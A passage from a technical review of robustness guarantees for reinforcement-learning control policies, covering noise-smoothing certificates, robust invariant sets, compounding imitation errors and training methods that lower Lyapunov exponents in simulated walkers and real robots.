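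The same proof works for noise in the commands, with B = η·√T, and gives a tighter bound than KL. When η is 1% of the noise over 1,000 steps, the bound on the change in probability falls from 0.16 to 0.13. At 10%, the KL bound no longer rules anything out, but this one still guarantees a success rate of at least 47% if the original rate was 99.9%. If the original rate was 95%, it guarantees only 6%.

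Kumar and colleagues tested their method on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes to estimate each certified reward. On a cart-pole task and a version of Pong that ends after one goal (about 100 steps), the noisy policy's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an ordinary policy earned under attack. The certificate became useless in the full game of Pong, which continues until one player has 21 goals.

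The full game isn't much more sensitive than a single round. After a goal, only the paddles' positions and the ball's momentum carry over, so an early error has little effect on later rounds. But the certificate uses no information about the physics, so it has to allow for a game in which one early error spoils every later reward. It therefore assumes the same worst case for a chaotic walk as for a stable gait that quickly recovers from each error.

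Later work has kept the noise and generalised the bound. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers several ways of measuring the size of the errors. It also confirms that more noise makes a policy more robust, but that too much lowers the reward. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* bounds a score that gives more weight to bad episodes:

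(1/β)·ln( average of e^(β·reward) ), with β < 0.

If a walker earns 1,000 in 99% of episodes and nothing in the other 1%, its average reward is 990. With β = −0.01, its score is 460, because the rare failures dominate the average inside the logarithm. Policies trained to avoid risk this way generally had higher certified bounds, especially for larger sensor errors. Very strong risk aversion made the policies so cautious that their bounds fell again.

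An engineer can also count failures instead of proving something about individual errors. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs 10,000 episodes for each combination of disturbances to the state and the actions, then calculates an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. In one test, a policy trained with PPO had to steer a simulated robot to a goal without exceeding a safety budget. It failed in 10.6% of episodes without disturbances and in 10.6% to 11.1% with them, a difference small enough to be chance. The upper limits were between 11.3% and 11.8%, well above the permitted 5%. Nearly all the failures were safety violations. The policy would have been unacceptable even with perfect sensors, so a tighter per-step certificate couldn't have fixed it. The failure count depends on how the test generates disturbances, and a more skilful attacker might cause more failures.

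### Staying within a safe range

In many tasks, the robot only has to avoid falling, whatever path it takes. A guarantee that it won't fall can hold long after its path can no longer be predicted.

The map x → 3.9x(1−x) is chaotic, with λ ≈ 0.49. If an error of up to ±0.01 is added at every step, two runs with different errors become unrelated after about nine steps. But any run that starts between 0.047 and 0.985 stays in that range, whatever the errors are. The map's maximum is 0.975, so the error can raise x to at most 0.985. The lowest value x can reach from the range comes from the upper end, where 3.9 × 0.985 × 0.015 − 0.01 ≈ 0.0476.

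If x below 0.02 counts as a fall, this system never falls. If the limit is 0.1, the argument doesn't rule out a fall, because the range includes values below 0.1. The guarantee also depends on the size of the errors. With errors of up to 0.02, x can reach 0.995 and then drop slightly below zero. From there, the map makes it more negative at every step and it never returns. Doubling the error therefore removes the guarantee, although λ for the error-free map is the same in both cases.

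The general version is a *robust invariant set*, a set S of safe states such that

f(s, a) is in S for every s in S and every action a within η of π(s).

A per-step certificate supplies η. If the robot starts in S, its first action keeps it there, and so does every later one. This is the same step-by-step argument as in the exact case, except that the two runs only have to stay in the same set. A robot could therefore walk chaotically and still have a proof that it would never fall.

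Proving this for a walker is much harder than for a map of one number. The condition must hold at every state in S, not just those a test run visits, and a walker's state has 18 numbers and many possible contact modes. S must also be small enough to exclude states from which the walker falls, but large enough that no permitted action leads out of it. Wendl and colleagues considered even a worst-case guarantee for a single run infeasible for MuJoCo walkers.

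A proof that covers a whole region is also less sensitive to small model errors than a prediction of one path. *Featurized Occupation Measures for Structured Global Search in Numerical Optimal Control* (2026) proves this for functions that give a lower bound on the cost from every state and time. If the real physics differs from the model by a limited amount, the bound still holds with a larger tolerance, and the errors add to that tolerance instead of multiplying from step to step.

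### Small errors can build up without chaos

A low sensitivity at each step doesn't guarantee a good outcome even when nothing is chaotic. Suppose a robot's sideways error x follows

x(t+1) = 0.9·x(t) + a(t).

If the policy does nothing (a = 0), a deviation shrinks by 10% per step. Under the policy a = 0.15x, a sensor error of 0.01 changes the command by only 0.0015, which is an excellent per-step certificate. But the closed loop is x(t+1) = 1.05·x(t), so a deviation of 0.001 grows to 1 in 142 steps. The policy a = −0.15x has the same certificate, yet it makes the deviation shrink by 25% per step. The certificate limits how strongly a policy reacts to a change in its observations, but it doesn't determine whether that reaction corrects the robot's motion or makes it worse.

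Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a robot learning from demonstrations can fall into this trap without any warning in the data. In their setting, an expert controls a system whose disturbances fade exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all. The learner sees the expert's states and actions but can't try anything out. Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own data. The theorem covers every method that produces a smooth, deterministic policy, and it also allows random noise of a fixed size. For some systems, the error over an episode of H steps is at least a constant times

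1.05^H · ε,

until it reaches a ceiling that depends on how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. The factor is about 130 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

The proof uses two possible systems, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other, and the demonstrations don't contain enough information to identify the learner's system. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert well makes at least one of the systems unstable, so small errors there grow exponentially.

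In a simulation of such a system, a network trained directly on the expert's actions kept drifting further off course. Random commands caused larger errors at first, but these didn't build up, and over time they were smaller than the errors of any learned policy. A policy that carried out four or eight planned actions before observing the state again did better than one that observed it at every step.

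The theorem describes the worst case. It doesn't apply if the learner knows the physics, since the learner could then consider only policies that keep the system stable. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation works well when the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states. But they show that if the system is unstable without control, there are tasks on which every method that learns only from recorded demonstrations fails.

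The KL argument, in which noise made small changes harmless, requires the change in the mean command to stay below η at every state the robot reaches. The result for noisy policies is consistent with this argument, because a learner's error is small at the states the expert visited but can grow as the robot drifts away from them. In the example above, the gap between the learner's command and the expert's is 0.15x, so it increases with every step of drift. A certificate checked only along recorded episodes doesn't establish that the change stays below η, because sensor errors can lead the robot to states that no recording contains.

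## Can training make the controlled motion less sensitive?

A per-step certificate is more informative about the outcome if the closed loop amplifies differences slowly. The policy is part of that loop, so changing the policy can change the growth rate λ even though the body and the floor stay the same. Several groups have tried to train policies that lower λ without giving up much reward.

### Rewards that leave some movements free

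Young and Pugeault trace much of the chaos to the reward. On Humanoid Walk, for example, the reward depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso. Two humanoids can bend their knees and elbows differently and earn the same reward, so training does little to make their limb positions converge. This explanation also fits the negative exponents of SAC and TD3 on Pointmass and the two cart-pole tasks, where Young and Pugeault note that the reward favours keeping the system in one place.

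This can't be the whole explanation, because Dreamer V3 had positive exponents on the same simple tasks with the same rewards. The tasks with less restrictive rewards also involve more complicated bodies that touch the floor, so comparing tasks doesn't separate these two causes.

Changing only the reward while keeping the same body is more informative. *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) did this with a simulated 30 cm pendulum whose pivot could only move up and down. Shaking the pivot fast enough keeps the pendulum upright, though it continues to swing slightly. Andrejev trained one SAC policy with a penalty on the squared angle from vertical and another with a penalty on the Lyapunov exponent, measured over a quarter of a second. Both kept the pendulum upright. The squared-angle policy left it moving irregularly, while the exponent policy caught a falling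 pendulum at 15 degrees and reduced its swing to ±0.01 degrees around a position 0.25 degrees from vertical.

Some of this gap may come from the size of the penalties. At one degree, the squared-angle penalty of 25φ² (φ in radians) was less than 0.008 per step, so removing the last degree of swing would have barely increased the policy's reward.

The exponent also couldn't be the only reward. If the pivot keeps accelerating downward faster than gravity, the pendulum is stable upright and the exponent is low, so Andrejev had to add a penalty for moving the pivot more than 10 cm from its centre.

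### Penalising the spread of imagined futures

Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training that was meant to lower the exponent. Dreamer V3 learns a model whose predictions are partly random, so the model can produce several plausible futures from the same state, and the penalty uses these futures.

1. Start three imagined runs from the current state.
2. In each run, draw an action from the policy and let the model predict the next state. The model also updates its memory, a list of numbers that summarises the run so far.
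3. Calculate the variance among the three predicted states and among the three memories, and add both to the penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the end of the imagined runs, which last 15 steps in these experiments.

The policy then minimises

L = L_Dreamer + Σ [ Var(S_t) + Var(H_t) ],

where L_Dreamer is the ordinary training loss, S_t is the set of predicted states at step t, and H_t is the set of memories. If the three runs predict torso tilts of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.17 radians, the variance is about 0.0009. If the tilts were ten times as far apart, it would be a hundred times larger.

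This variance is only a substitute for the exponent. It comes from randomness in the model and in the choice of actions, whereas the exponent describes how the real closed loop enlarges a given difference. A policy could reduce the variance simply by choosing actions whose effects the model predicts confidently. Young and Pugeault note that the method may work less well where the model predicts the motion poorly.

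| Task | λ, ordinary | λ, with penalty | Change in reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | +1% |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | −1% |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | +11% |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | −1% |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 0% |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | +8% |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | −8% |

Only Pointmass changed from separation to convergence. The exponent fell by more than half on Walker Stand but by only 13% on Walker Walk, where a difference of 10⁻⁴ now takes 66 steps to reach size one instead of 57. The exponent rose on Cartpole Swingup. Rewards stayed about the same or rose on most tasks, but fell by 8% on Cheetah Run. Each figure is an average over only three training runs.

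Young and Pugeault then added Gaussian noise to every observation on six of the tasks, leaving out Pointmass. They had trained all the policies without noise. The penalty clearly improved Dreamer V3's reward on four tasks but made little difference on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run.

The gains in reward under noise don't match the changes in the exponent λ. Walker Stand had the largest fall in λ but no clear gain, while Cartpole Swingup gained reward despite a higher λ. On Walker Stand, the penalty kept noisy runs closer together, but that doesn't necessarily increase reward. On Cartpole Swingup, the penalty must have helped in some other way, perhaps by improving how the policy handles errors too large for the exponent to describe.

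In *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, Young (2026) describes the penalty as a tuneable trade-off between performance and predictability. A heavier penalty might lower the walkers' exponents further but also reduce their reward somewhat.

### Training a policy to follow its best run

GIFT, the fine-tuning method that Young and Pugeault published in 2026, needs no model of the environment. It starts from a policy that has already learned the task. The researchers run this policy from 128 starting states for 1,000 steps each and keep the sequence of observations from the run with the highest total reward. They then continue training with a new reward for following this recording:

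r = 1 / (1 + κ²·‖o(t+1) − τ‖²), with κ² = 17/3.

They find the recorded observation closest to the current observation, o(t), and use the observation recorded right after it as the target τ. The reward is 1 if the next observation matches the target exactly, 0.5 at a distance of 0.42, and 0.15 at a distance of 1. Every observed quantity counts toward the distance, so the knees and elbows now matter as much as the torso. This stage does not use the original task reward.

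Young and Pugeault tested GIFT on six tasks, again training each method three times on each task. The table gives λ per step.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
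| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

With SAC, the exponent fell by a factor of 8 to 56. The reward rose slightly on Humanoid Walk, from 919.6 to 939.7, and was almost unchanged on Walker Walk. Young and Pugeault report an average gain of 9% on the three humanoid tasks, which they attribute to fewer falls. Most of that average comes from Humanoid Run, where the reward after fine-tuning was 345.5 ± 93.5, so the true gain there could be much smaller.

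The remaining exponents may be close to the lowest possible value. If a policy can't sense the walker's position along the track, it can't correct a difference in that position, and this alone keeps λ from going below zero.

Young and Pugeault write that GIFT lowers the exponent by about an order of magnitude for both SAC and PPO, but the largest reduction they report for PPO is about threefold. On Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose from 0.0455 to 0.0526, although the uncertainty in both numbers is large enough that the increase could be due to chance. PPO's reward on that task fell from 960.5 to 903.8.

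The PPO humanoids had low exponents but had failed to learn their tasks. Even their best recording was a failure, so following it didn't help. On Humanoid Stand, fine-tuning lowered the exponent from 0.0116 to 0.0036, but the reward also dropped from 83.5 to 13.3.

GIFT can also have problems with policies that work well. Young and Pugeault warn that a robot may not converge to the recording if it starts far from every recorded state. The best run may also pass through states that are inherently unstable or hard to control. And if the observations leave out part of the state, the robot can match the recorded observations while the hidden part differs.

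### What slower growth is worth

With GIFT, SAC has an exponent of λ = 0.0034 on Humanoid Walk, so a single initial error grows about 30-fold in 1,000 steps. A difference of 10⁻⁴ would grow to about 0.003 by the end of the episode. At the original exponent of 0.1918, the same difference would reach 1 after 48 steps.

Errors that recur at every step are harder to contain. By the formula for accumulated displacements, a new displacement of 0.001 at each step adds up to 1 after about 436 steps, compared with 28 before fine-tuning. The two episodes would still separate well before they end.

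But after fine-tuning, a certificate roughly eight or nine times tighter would help, because displacements below about 0.00012 would keep the total under 1 for all 1,000 steps. At λ = 0.1918, the displacements would have to be below about 10⁻⁸⁴, which no sensor or computer could achieve. These estimates use an average growth rate, and Young and Pugeault report no tests of GIFT with sensor noise that could confirm them.

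### Smoother actions

Other methods train the policy itself to be smoother. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) penalises the squared difference between the policy's actions in consecutive states. The penalty's weight rises steadily from zero so that the policy can first learn what earns reward.

The penalty compares only the actions in successive states, but it also brings the actions in some neighbouring states closer together. Suppose two postures can both lead to the same next posture. If the action in each has to be close to the action in that next posture, the two actions must also be close to each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between these two actions is at most twice the average penalty.

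In tests, the method reduced rapid changes in the motor commands by 63% on average. On a one-legged hopper trained with SAC, it earned a reward of 1,846, compared with 1,114 for ordinary training, when every reading could be off by up to half its usual spread. The method also reduced oscillation on a real robot.

A policy that changes its action less should be easier to certify with a small η, but the closed loop may not amplify differences more slowly, since a smooth policy can still react in the wrong direction to a lean. Ahn and colleagues report no Lyapunov exponents. The higher reward under noise is good evidence of robustness to sensor errors, but smaller disturbances to the commands could explain it without any change in λ.

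### Moving away from failure-prone policies

A policy can also be fragile because its gait comes close to a fall. Rahn and colleagues found that one small training update could make some policies fail, and they looked for ways to reach steadier ones.

They began by blending the parameters of two policies with similar rewards but different fragility. Blends of policies from different training runs often performed terribly, but when both policies came from the same run, the reward seldom collapsed at any point between them, even if they were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. This suggested that a fragile policy could become steadier through small steps without passing through bad policies.

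Rahn and colleagues therefore filtered the updates that TD3 proposed. Before accepting one, they sampled many further updates from both the current and the proposed policy, and ran an episode with each resulting policy. They then compared the average of the worst 10% of rewards on each side, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). They rejected the update if the proposed policy's CVaR was more than a small tolerance below the current policy's.

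After 40 training steps, this procedure had lowered the left-tail probability (the chance that an update cuts the reward by more than half) further than ordinary TD3 did. Rahn and colleagues chose not to filter on that probability because a very poor policy can score low on it just by having little reward to lose. The PPO humanoids' low exponents are misleading for much the same reason. CVaR avoids this problem because it is low whenever the rewards are low.

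The procedure is expensive, since every proposed update requires many full episodes. Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, try to get a similar effect without them. PPO normally uses a second network, the critic, to predict the average future reward. Jabs and colleagues replace it with one that predicts a whole distribution of possible rewards, then lower the score of actions where this distribution has heavy tails, as measured by its kurtosis. Another version uses skewness, a measure of asymmetry. (As printed, the skewness formula has an odd effect. It subtracts the skewness itself, which is negative for a long tail of low rewards, so it raises the score in exactly those cases.)

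They measured fragility by applying many different single updates to each finished policy and calculating the standard deviation of the resulting rewards. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates | Kurtosis penalty | Skewness penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 105.5 | 89.1 | 77.1 | 98.2 |
| HalfCheetah | 264.6 | 369.7 | 413.2 | 287.6 |
| Hopper | 234.3 | 207.1 | 57.8 | 142.3 |
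| Walker2D | 799.4 | 643.3 | 196.1 | 226.8 |

The kurtosis penalty cut the spread by about 75% on Walker2D and Hopper but increased it by 56% on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps where the ordinary critic poorly predicts how much rewards vary after an update. The variation in the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the variation in actual rewards on HalfCheetah, but only 0.20 on Walker2D. Ant and Hopper, at about 0.5, fit the same pattern, but four tasks are too few to establish it. Replacing the critic without adding a penalty increased the spread on Walker2D to 1,246, so the improvement there seems to come from the penalty.

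These experiments change the policy's parameters, not its observations or the robot's state. *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* formally links a reward that changes little when the parameters change to one that also tends to change little when the actions are disturbed. A steadier Walker2D policy might therefore cope better with the small action changes that a certificate permits, though Jabs and colleagues didn't test this.

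### An attempt at a proof

The improvements in exponents, rewards and spreads are all measurements of particular trained policies, not proofs, and most come from simulation. Zinage, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2026), in *ContractionPPO*, aim for a guarantee that nearby runs converge. They train a second network alongside the policy to produce a matrix M, which defines a way of measuring distance that can vary with the robot's state. If e is the difference between the robot's state and its target, the squared distance is V = eᵀMe, and training penalises the policy and M unless

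dV/dt ≤ −αV

holds with a safety margin to spare. Here α is the required rate of convergence. Measuring distance this way can help because two runs may briefly move apart in ordinary units while still converging overall.

The proof assumes that the physics is smooth, which a foot strike violates, and that the robot never leaves a certain region of states. Training also checks the condition only at sampled states, so the paper needs a theorem to extend it to the whole region. That theorem has a sign error. A larger α requires faster convergence, so it should make the condition harder to meet, but in the theorem it makes the condition easier to meet. For example, the condition holds for the equation dx/dt = x − x³ between −1 and 1 with M = 1 and α = 5, even though runs that start at 0.01 and −0.01 move apart toward 1 and −1. The theorem therefore doesn't certify the policy.

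The experiments are still of interest because they include a real four-legged robot. Zinage and colleagues had it do a handstand on a moving platform, and it stayed within 0.8 metres of its starting point, even in winds of up to 9.6 m/s that were not part of its training. With policies trained using ordinary PPO and the same task reward, the robot drifted beyond that distance and lost its balance. Over 2,500 episodes, the paper's results table lists no failures for the new method and a 99% failure rate for PPO, but its text gives average rates of 10% and 89%. When the method used a fixed distance measure instead of a learned one, every episode failed.
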